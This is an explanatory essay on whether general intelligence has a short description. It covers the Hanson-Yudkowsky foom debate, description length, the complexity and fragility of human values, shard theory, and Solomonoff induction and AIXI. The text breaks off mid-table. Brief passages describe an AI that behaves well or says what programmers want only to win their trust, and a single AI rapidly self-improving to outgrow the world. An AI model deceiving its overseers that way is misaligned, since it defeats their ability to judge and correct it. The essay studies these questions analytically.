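# Is general intelligence simple? Arguments about what it requires, the comparison with complex human values, and what follows for the speed of AI progress

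## What does it mean to call intelligence simple or complex?

AI researchers mostly use "intelligence" to mean the ability to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A calculator beats any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while a person can learn to farm, argue a case in court or write software. People who think intelligence is simple believe this breadth comes from a few principles of learning and reasoning, and that a machine built on them would learn the rest itself. Those who think it is complex believe breadth is the sum of a very large number of specific skills, facts and tools, which a machine would still have to acquire whatever principles it was built on.

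The best-known version of the dispute is a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They conducted most of it in late 2008, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 event. In audience votes at Jane Street, Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson gave his win little weight, on the grounds that contrarians usually win such debates.

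In December 2008 Yudkowsky asked how much of the problem of building AI "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". By 2011 he had compared what textbooks already explained about the mind with what they left open, and guessed that about ten insights were still missing, more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. His example of such an insight was Judea Pearl's mathematical account of causality, and he admitted that his estimate came more from a feel for the field than from calculation. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which owes its power far more to the quantity of things in it than to its layout.

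Hanson called the two sides "architecture", the overall design that organises a system's parts and its learning, and "content", the specific knowledge, skills and tools the system holds. The distinction is not sharp. Yudkowsky counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings, and Hanson remarked that a million little pieces of architecture would be content. So they disagreed partly about how much there is to discover, regardless of whether it is called architecture or content.

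### Takeoff and foom

Whether intelligence is simple or complex bears on how suddenly AI could become powerful. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It ends, according to *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, when a system is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. The entry calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts minutes, days or months, though many writers now say "slow" and "fast". The boundary is loose. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a two-year takeoff would support his argument as well as a one-week takeoff, though two years is soft by the forum's scale. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and, by his rounding, 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow.

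"Foom" is often used as slang for any fast takeoff, but in the debate it meant a very fast takeoff confined to one AI system or project. Hanson thought it quite likely that machines would make the world economy grow much faster, with everyone trading and copying the improvements. But he doubted that one team with a computer in a basement could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Byrnes restates that scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

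Hanson disputes the following argument for how simplicity could lead to foom. In this argument, powerful general insights into thinking remain undiscovered, and a mind must be restructured before it can use them. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. That AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all rival teams combined, and rebuilds itself around each one it finds. Eventually it thinks so well in general that it can learn the world's specific knowledge in a few weeks, having started with almost none. But if ability instead consists of countless small parts that each take a lot of work to make, no single discovery puts anyone far ahead. Hanson's *Irreducible Detail* gives this as the main reason for his scepticism about foom.

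### Short programs and long ones

Insights are hard to count, because people may divide the same idea into one insight or a dozen. An idea that can be written in one line may also take a century to find. Computer science has a stricter measure, called description length or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object.

The instruction *print "01" 500,000 times* produces a string of a million alternating bits, and at eight bits per character it occupies 192 bits. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters can compute them, so their description length is at most a few thousand bits. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that reproduces it, so the best anyone can do is write a program that quotes the whole record.

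Counting the possible programs shows why "almost certainly" is the right phrase. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,981 programs of 999,980 bits or less, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^19, or about one in 500,000, can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

The choice of programming language changes description lengths, but only by a limited amount. A program written in language B can run in language A with the help of an interpreter, which is a program in A that carries out instructions written in B. So for any object, the description length in A exceeds that in B by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else for one of a few hundred bits, because a language's designer can build the object into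 the language and then produce it with a single command.

No program can compute the description length of every string. A short program that produces an object proves that the object is simple, but proving that an object is complex is mostly impossible. In any fixed system of axioms, there is a limit above which no one can prove that a particular string has a description length greater than that limit. Someone who believes that intelligence has a short recipe could in principle settle the argument by producing it, while an opponent has to argue from indirect evidence.

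A short program can require a lot of computation. Printing a million alternating bits takes almost no work, while computing pi to a million bits requires arithmetic on very long numbers. Description length ignores this difference, so two programs of equal length count as equally simple even if one finishes in a second and the other takes billions of years. A short program can in principle play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no physical computer could finish calculating its first move. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, also has a short definition but is impossible to run in full. Proving that some intelligent behaviour has a short description therefore does not show whether anyone could ever build a machine that produces it.

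### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and their training makes the argument about architecture and content concrete. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The calculation uses a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before training these are close to random, so the guesses are worthless. The training data are examples with known answers. For each batch of examples, the training program measures how far the guesses are from the answers, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If θ stands for the parameters and L for the error, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the rate at which the error changes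 as each parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step a huge number of times. Computation, the third ingredient after parameters and data, is the total amount of arithmetic in training, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the quantity of data.

The update rule is part of the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into ability. The parameters hold what the network has learned. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) made this distinction before neural networks were widely popular. He expected the code of a working AI to be fairly small and the mind itself to be mostly a vast number of learned coefficients. He concluded, contrary to Yudkowsky's view, that an AI might gain little from improving its short code and find the coefficients too tangled to redesign.

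### Five things that can be simple

People who call intelligence simple may mean any of five things. One is that the **goal** is simple to state. The rules of chess, including what counts as checkmate, fit on a page, and "predict the next word" fits on a line. A short goal can still be extremely hard to achieve. Some goals may also be long. According to the thesis that human values are complex, nobody could state briefly what people want.

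People who call intelligence simple may mean that the **learning algorithm** is simple. Yudkowsky made a claim of this kind in 2008, when he wrote that intelligence consists in being able to learn many things, not in knowing them, and that deep insights make up most of the architecture that does the learning. Such an algorithm could be short even if a description of everything it learned would be long.

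Hanson, by contrast, was mainly describing the **finished system**, including everything it has learned or inherited. When Yudkowsky pointed to his own head and spoke of "this algorithm", Hanson answered that there were millions of algorithms in there. Whether he was right depends on what an adult mind contains, so a short account of how a newborn learns would not refute him.

The **search** that finds the algorithm can also be simple or complex. Yudkowsky called natural selection a single, simple and extremely slow algorithm, yet it produced the design of the human brain. A simple search can evidently find something intricate if it has enough time and a rich enough environment. A simple result can also require a long and difficult search. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism fit on a T-shirt, but physicists needed generations of experiments and false starts to reach them.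 If the principles of intelligence are similar, they could be short and still take a great deal of laborious research to discover.

The last candidate is the **measurement** of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can summarise much of the difference between people in a single number such as IQ. In 2011 Yudkowsky offered this common factor as one reason to think that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes. People good at different things may tend to have children together, abilities may reinforce one another, or brains may differ in some chemical resource that every task uses. None of these explanations requires a simple mechanism. A single number can also summarise something with many parts, as gross domestic product does for an economy.

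Separating these meanings shows that Hanson and Yudkowsky contradict each other less than they first appear to. A short learning algorithm can produce an enormous finished system. Yudkowsky's imagined AI ends up full of content because it reads the Internet, and Hanson granted that some architectures are better than others. They disagreed about how fast a good learning algorithm can turn data into content, and whether one team's algorithm could do it so much faster than everyone else's that the rest of the world's head start would stop mattering.

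An imaginary language model, a network that has learned to predict text, shows how far the meanings can diverge within one system. Say that it has ten billion parameters and that each takes up 16 bits, which makes 160 billion bits in all. Its goal is a single line. A bare-bones training program might run to 100,000 characters, or 800,000 bits, so the stored parameters take up 200,000 times as much room as the program that produced them. It is tempting to conclude that the model is really simple, since such a short program made it. But the program made it out of data. Anyone who wanted to regenerate the same parameters from scratch would need the program, the training text and whatever random numbers the process used, which gives the bound

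K(model) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + a small constant,

where K stands for description length. The program's term is tiny, and the data may run to trillions of bits. The 160 billion bits of storage are only an upper limit too, since many of them may be redundant, and the true description length could be a good deal lower. The length of the training program alone sets no limit on it. Run that same program on the records of a million chess games instead of on English prose, and it yields a different set of parameters, which hold different content.

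## Why might human values be complex if intelligence is not?

People who believe that good reasoning has a short description often believe that human values have a very long one. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks a machine could learn about the world from a few principles, but that even the shortest statement of what people want would be long. If he is right, making an AI capable could be much easier than giving it the right goals.

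In *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry he last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must finish an AI's goals before they switch it on, so it cannot study humans or take their advice later. He claims that its goals would need to have a large description length, and that any goal simple enough for a few lines of code would lead it to do the wrong things. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any ability could pursue almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if good goals were short enough for a careful programmer to type in.

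As evidence, Yudkowsky offers the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that we can't shorten the list by treating items such as freedom only as means to happiness, even though freedom tends to make people happier. He expects that a very powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would not give people freedom, but would instead produce a large number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. Anyone who finds that outcome terrible must care about something besides happiness.

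### Complexity, incompressibility and fragility

Yudkowsky divides his thesis into three claims, which he calls intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Intrinsic complexity means that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He imagines a human trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer the human gives adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

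Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce these facts to one elegant principle fail. Yudkowsky's examples are Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to finding better ways of compressing what we sense. He admits that no single demonstration refutes every such proposal, but his general reason for expecting them to fail is that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes.

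Yudkowsky's figure is a correct upper bound, but the true proportion is far smaller. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79, or about one in 6 × 10²³, has a description that short. His figure would be roughly right for a saving of ten bits, but the saving here is ten bytes, or eighty bits.

Even the stronger figure is weak evidence about human values, because it applies to a string drawn at random, with every string equally likely, and human values did not come from a random draw. English prose and the digits of pi both compress well, although neither would ever turn up in such a draw. The same count could also be applied to a method of reasoning written down in 1,000 bytes, and it would then suggest that good reasoning has no short description, which Yudkowsky denies.

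A better reason to expect human values to have no short description is that natural selection gave our ancestors many separate drives, each of which helped them reproduce. As LessWrong's *Complexity of value* points out, those drives now operate whether or not they still help us reproduce, so there is no reason to expect them to reduce to one another. The entry allows that only some human values may matter morally, and that those might be simple enough to state.

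Fragility means that a small error in the specification destroys most of the value. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness achieves none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes might specify that a conscious being must enjoy the happiness. The comparison on LessWrong is with dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. If an AI had every human value except novelty, people might relive one optimal experience for ever.

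Complex values are not necessarily fragile. A photograph can take millions of bits to describe and still be recognisable with 5 per cent of its pixels missing, while a phone number is short but useless if one digit is wrong. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the researcher Katja Grace, founder of the project AI Impacts, asks whether human values are more like the photograph or the phone number. She notes that the usual illustrations of fragility involve a person who tries to define value in words and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. She thinks it should be possible to do better than that, and is not convinced that the problem is "world-destroyingly hard".

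One way to do better is to let a machine learn values from examples, as image-recognition programs learn what a cat looks like without anyone defining a cat. Yudkowsky accepts that values would require something like this, but warns that the examples may not determine every detail. If every good outcome in the training data contains conscious people, the machine cannot learn from the data that consciousness matters. If 50 bytes of the definition are missing, there are 2^400 ways to complete it. Grace asks how many of those would be disastrous, which cannot be worked out from the number of possibilities alone.

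### Is there a core to reasoning but not to values?

Yudkowsky contrasts values with the ability to answer factual questions. In his view, factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection favoured people who could work out where to find fruit, which snakes were poisonous and who was plotting against them. This gave human brains enough of the core to later discover how the planets move and develop general relativity, because every factual question depends on it. An AI that learns to answer many different factual questions should also acquire the core, and go on to answer questions unlike any in its training.

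He thinks that values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well in some situations may still behave badly in a very different one. He would even be suspicious of an AI that gave correct moral answers to entirely new problems, because he thinks it would more likely have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

The two rules describe an ideal reasoner, but they may not amount to a usable method. Solomonoff induction is the exact version of this ideal. The rules rank hypotheses but don't help anyone come up with them. A machine that tried every program of up to 100 bits, roughly the space a twelve-letter word takes up, would have to test about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. At a billion programs a second, that would take about 80 trillion years. Anything that reasons well in practice therefore needs shortcuts, such as useful concepts or a sense of which ideas to try first, and nobody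 knows how long a description of those shortcuts would be. Yudkowsky claims only that factual reasoning reduces to simple notions "in an ideal sense".

A shared core of intelligence may have been necessary to get from fruit to general relativity, but it was not enough by itself. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone did physics, and Einstein relied on mathematics that many generations had built up.

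A more defensible claim is that values lack whatever ties factual skills together. A machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make similar mistakes in economics, and failed predictions will expose the fault in both. But a machine that cares only about paperclips can forecast the weather as well as one that cares about people, and no failed forecast will push it towards kinder goals. Critics answer that trainers can provide that push by penalising bad conduct, just as they penalise wrong answers. Penalties work for conduct that trainers can observe and judge, but they don't separate a machine that has the intended values from one that behaves well only to win approval, since both receive the same marks.

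The contrast also depends on whether one compares methods of learning or the content learned. A full account of the facts about the world would be very long too, but people don't usually take this as evidence that reasoning is complex, because a short method could be enough to learn the facts. A short method might also be enough to learn what people value. Yudkowsky's claim allows for this, because he denies that there is a "simple and non-meta solution" to an AI's goals, and an instruction to find out what people want would be a meta solution. So the disagreement is about whether a short instruction of that kind would work.

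### Could values grow from a few inborn rewards?

Children acquire values without anyone writing them down, so a short method might give an AI human values by copying that process. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot specify most values directly. For example, to make people afraid whenever they think about death, genes would have to build a circuit that connects to the neurons representing death. But people learn the concept of death, and it probably does not form in a predictable place in the brain. A designer who wants an AI to value trees faces the same difficulty, because before training nobody knows which parameters will represent a tree.

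But signals from the eyes arrive in a predictable place, so genes could build a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a reward. Turner concludes that the inborn machinery is relatively simple and that values develop from it through learning.

Turner argues that people blind from birth still care about others even though their brains develop a very different layout. He takes this as evidence against the view that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same place, where an inborn circuit could find it. He had earlier raised his estimate of the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought from 4 to 8 per cent, but in August 2022 he put it at about 3 per cent.

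Turner and Quintin Pope have proposed shard theory, an account of how rewards become values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then influence the person's later decisions in similar situations, and many such influences together make up what the person values.

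Steven Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning with inborn rewards. Neither part has to be very simple. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of shard theory, he says a network counts as learning from scratch if its parameters start out random, even if its designers chose which layers connect. He also expects the inborn rewards to change as people grow up, as when sex drive increases at puberty, so a full description of them would have to include when they change.

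Several commenters on Turner's essay thought he underestimated what genes can do. Animals used internal signals to regulate hunger and other bodily states long before they had large brains. Genes could define goals in terms of those signals and leave the brain to learn what affects them. Genes could also give a learned concept a rough starting point. In imprinting, for example, an inborn circuit responds to a crude cue that usually picks out a young bird's mother, and the bird then learns her other features. Sometimes this fails and a gosling may follow a person instead.

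If Turner is broadly right, the bound from the case of the language model has a counterpart for people:

K(adult values) ≤ K(inborn rewards) + K(learning algorithm) + K(experience) + a small constant.

The rewards and the learning algorithm have to fit in the genome, along with the instructions for the rest of the body, but a lifetime's experience may contain an enormous amount of information. An adult's values can therefore be complex even if the rewards are simple, just as a trained network can be complex even if its training program is short. Simple rewards would still weaken the contrast with intelligence, since both could then develop from a compact starting point and a great deal of experience. However, two machines with different rewards can learn the same physics from the same observations and still pursue different goals, so a designer who hopes to reproduce human values this way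 has to get the rewards right, and perhaps much of the upbringing as well.

In theory, the recipe could be even shorter. Yudkowsky imagines a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, with about 100 states that reruns evolution until it has created and discarded a hundred billion intelligent species, then picks one that resembles humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, its instructions fit in 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. If it had to be told which species to pick, that would add only 37 bits. Measured by description length alone, human values would be simpler than almost any string of 1,000 bytes.

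Running the program would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings, which Yudkowsky considers unacceptable. He therefore limits his thesis to methods that developers could feasibly and acceptably use. The same program would produce intelligence, so if computing power is unlimited, values and intelligence both have short descriptions. A fair comparison has to limit computing power for both, and the ideal reasoner with its two rules would exceed that limit too.

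### Can a machine work out values from behaviour?

Another short instruction would be to watch what people do and infer what they want, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make mistakes, a machine has to infer both a person's reward function R, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and their planner p, the process that turns those wants into behaviour, including their biases. Together these produce the person's policy, p(R) = π, which is a complete rule for what they do in each situation and is all the machine can observe.

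Say that Anna eats cake every evening. She may want cake and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid cake but plan so badly that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and eat cake out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does. Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation in such cases, but Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity does not help here.

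Any explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, because applying p to R gives π. So no explanation can be shorter than the shortest description of π by more than a small constant. But some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. This takes little more to describe than π alone. Another pairs a planner that always chooses the highest reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, so every mistake counts as exactly what the person wanted.

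Every explanation also has an opposite that produces the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and reversing both signs adds only a few bits. If the true explanation is that a man loves his children and looks after them fairly well, an almost equally simple one is that he hates them and is very bad at acting on that hatred. Watching him for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of π.

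Mindermann and Armstrong's proof requires that the programming language can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. This excludes languages in which a designer has built in the correct explanation as a single symbol.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every bias precisely. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes one person changes their mind. These are reasons to believe the conjecture, but Mindermann and Armstrong do not claim to have proved it.

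Mindermann and Armstrong's result is the best formal support for a difference between reasoning and values. Yudkowsky identified a preference for simple hypotheses that match the evidence as the core of factual reasoning, and this preference fails to recover values even with perfect evidence. But the result doesn't show that values need a long description, because the missing information could be small. One bit is enough to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a machine could infer the rest if it were given a few simple assumptions about what people want and how they plan, which it could not get from observation alone. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational.

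### Knowing values and pursuing them

Language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore expect giving AI good goals to be easier than they thought. His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said.

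Barnett was writing about how to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by hurling her out of it. Barnett thought that GPT-4's successors would soon judge such outcomes about as well as an average person, so programmers could use their answers as the function. In his view, the complexity of value means only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be ignorant of them.

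Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He thinks complexity matters because designers have to make an AI want what humans value, and the ability to predict human values does not make it want them. A fraudster may understand exactly what a victim hopes for without wanting the victim to have it. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky wrote that the wish story is meant to show that human values have a long description, and is not about an AI. The length of that description matters to a larger argument about what designers must get a superintelligence to want.

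One commenter summarized Barnett's position as a very short program that asks GPT what is good and uses the answer, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and solves nothing. Barnett's defenders answered that designers could build a language model into an AI, where, unlike a stranger on the phone, it would have all the AI's information and keep up with its decisions.

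Another participant pointed out that the length of a goal's description depends on what the AI already knows. The better an AI's model of the world, the fewer bits it takes to specify human values within that model. But other goals become shorter to describe too. If training favours goals with short descriptions, human values need a shorter description than every competing goal that leads to the same behaviour in training for training to select them. A better model of the world does not guarantee this.

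Barnett and his critics also meant different things by human values. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make when asked. Yudkowsky often means what people would want if they knew far more and had thought for much longer, which a language model cannot simply learn from existing text. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that existing language models did care about people's preferences, but that this might not last once AI became much more powerful and pursued its goals harder. He would be more hopeful if developers could make language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters for bad requests and answers.

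## What can a very short program do?

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, which prefers simple hypotheses that match the evidence, has an exact mathematical definition. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the original version, which fits in a few lines, in 1964. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended it to choose actions as well as make predictions. Their work is the best reason to think that intelligence could be simple in principle, because the definitions are short and people can prove what would follow from them. But no computer can carry them out, and in 2006 Shane Legg proved that any program a computer can run must be complex to come close to the same generality.

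### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Anything a computer can store, including weather records and films, can be written as such a sequence. The method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a new bit arrives, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match it. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

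Suppose the bits so far are 01010101. A 6-bit program that prints only zeros is ruled out, even though it started with the highest weight. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 for ever still fits, with a weight of 1/1,024. So does an 18-bit program that prints 01010101 and then ones for ever, with a weight of 1/262,144. If these were the only two left, the method would give the next bit a 256 in 257 chance of being 0. The 18-bit program stays in the calculation, and if the next bit is a 1, it will be the one that still fits.

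In symbols, the weight of a string x is

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that x continues with the bit b is ξ(xb)/ξ(x).

The method makes an error when it gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. If the true sequence has description length K, the method makes at most K errors, however long the sequence goes on. This is because the shortest program for the sequence always matches, so the total weight of the matching programs never falls below 2^−K. That total starts at 1 or less, and each error cuts it by at least half, so more than K errors would take it below 2^−K. For the binary digits of pi, K is at most a few thousand bits, so the method would make at most a few thousand errors, without being told that the digits are pi's.

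*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a related bound on the square of the gap between 1 and the probability that the method gives to the correct bit at each step. Over the whole infinite sequence, these squares add up to at most ½ ln 2 · K, or about 347 if K is 1,000 bits. Because this total is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the gap at step t is smaller than 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

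The method also works when outcomes depend on chance. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the method's probability for heads would approach 70 per cent, though nobody can predict each toss. The same is true of any random process whose probabilities a program can compute.

As with description lengths, a different programming language changes the error bound only by a constant, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible language. But this can take a long time, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough language makes the bound arbitrarily large. For example, a language could copy out whatever follows an opening 0, and run ordinary programs only if they open with a 1 and a million-bit password. The copying programs give all strings of the same length equal weight, and together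 they outweigh the ordinary programs for about the first million bits. Until then, the predictions are hardly better than coin tosses, even if the sequence simply alternates between 0 and 1.

### From prediction to action

Hutter's extension is an agent called AIXI. After each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

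aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

The line is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be AIXI's environment. U is a universal computer, which runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ and produces observations (o) and rewards (r). The sum on the far right adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular history, so it is Solomonoff's formula with actions included. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step, k, to the last step, m. Multiplying the two gives more weight to futures that have high rewards and that simple programs would produce.

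The rest of the line describes the planning. At each step, a Σ sums over everything AIXI might observe, and a "max" picks the best action. They alternate because AIXI sees the result of one action before it chooses the next, as a chess player considers a move, then the possible replies, then the best answer to each reply. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that leads to the highest total.

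The formula contains nothing about sight, language, logic or chess. Hutter argues that AIXI would learn such things if they helped it to collect reward. He compares the formula to the rule z → z² + c, which produces endlessly detailed fractal pictures, and sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should not have a simple description too, but he thinks any model of human intelligence will probably be messy. AIXI would need a lot of experience, because it starts with essentially no knowledge of the world. A robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

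Hutter has proved less about AIXI than about prediction. He proves that AIXI's forecasts of its actions' consequences converge on the truth in any computable environment, and that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. The second result is weak, because it would also hold for an agent that was the best in one peculiar environment and did badly everywhere else. Hutter expects that AIXI learns about as fast as any agent could, but he labels this a claim. He and Legg later based a measure of intelligence on the same weights, and AIXI has the highest possible score on it by construction.

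An agent that chooses actions cannot have a guarantee as strong as Solomonoff's error bound for prediction. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two doors that lock behind it, with a lifetime of reward behind one and nothing behind the other. In an equally simple world, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent picks, it gets nothing in one of those worlds, and better reasoning would not help. So a few lines of mathematics define a nearly perfect predictor, and probably an excellent agent in worlds where it can recover from early mistakes.

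### The cost of a short definition

Neither definition takes computing time into account. To apply Solomonoff's method, a computer would have to determine which programs match the sequence so far. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify these. A computer could run every program for longer and longer and update its estimates, which would eventually converge on the right values, but no procedure could determine how close they were at any given time.

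Hutter's answer is AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t units of time per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will collect. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl admits only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate. It first searches every possible proof up to a chosen length to find these programs. Then, at each step, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs, so each step takes time proportional to t · 2^l.

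If l is 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters or about two lines of code, then 2^l is about 10^301. A computer that could run 10^18 of these programs every second would need about 10^283 seconds for one step, more than 10^265 times the age of the universe. If l is a million bits, still small for a piece of software, then 2^l is about 10^301,030.

AIXItl is also only as good as the best program on its list. Hutter describes a simpler time-limited version that would outplay any chess program that searches every line of play within the time t. He calls it practically useless even ignoring the factor of 2^l, because a program that searches that way in a reasonable time plays chess very badly. AIXItl avoids this weakness because its list includes programs with clever shortcuts. But someone still has to choose l, and the guarantee is worth little unless a capable program of l bits exists. Yudkowsky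 and Hanson disagree about whether one exists at a modest length, and an argument based on AIXItl has to assume an answer.

Practical versions do not consider every possible program. The most powerful one by 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, instead used a data-compression method that predicts each bit from the few before it, and it sampled possible futures at random rather than working through all of them. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way. An earlier program, which searched through possible programs in a carefully chosen order, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

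These results show that one short learning method can pick up several different skills. They provide less evidence about AIXI, the ideal it approximates, because the changes that made MC-AIXI-CTW fast enough to run also made it far less general. It can find patterns in the recent past, but it can't represent most of what a program can compute.

### Every predictor has a blind spot

Could a better design avoid this loss of generality? In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a simple predictor that a computer can actually run could learn everything Solomonoff's method can. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. It has to return a guess for the next bit after any string, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

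His first result favours simplicity. A very simple predictor can learn a very complex sequence. For example, a million random bits followed by endless zeros take about a million bits to describe, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the random part is over. A slightly more complex predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, even a block of a million random bits. Its program can still be short because it copies the block from the data after seeing it.

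However, for every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Consider a toy predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, run the predictor and always write the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

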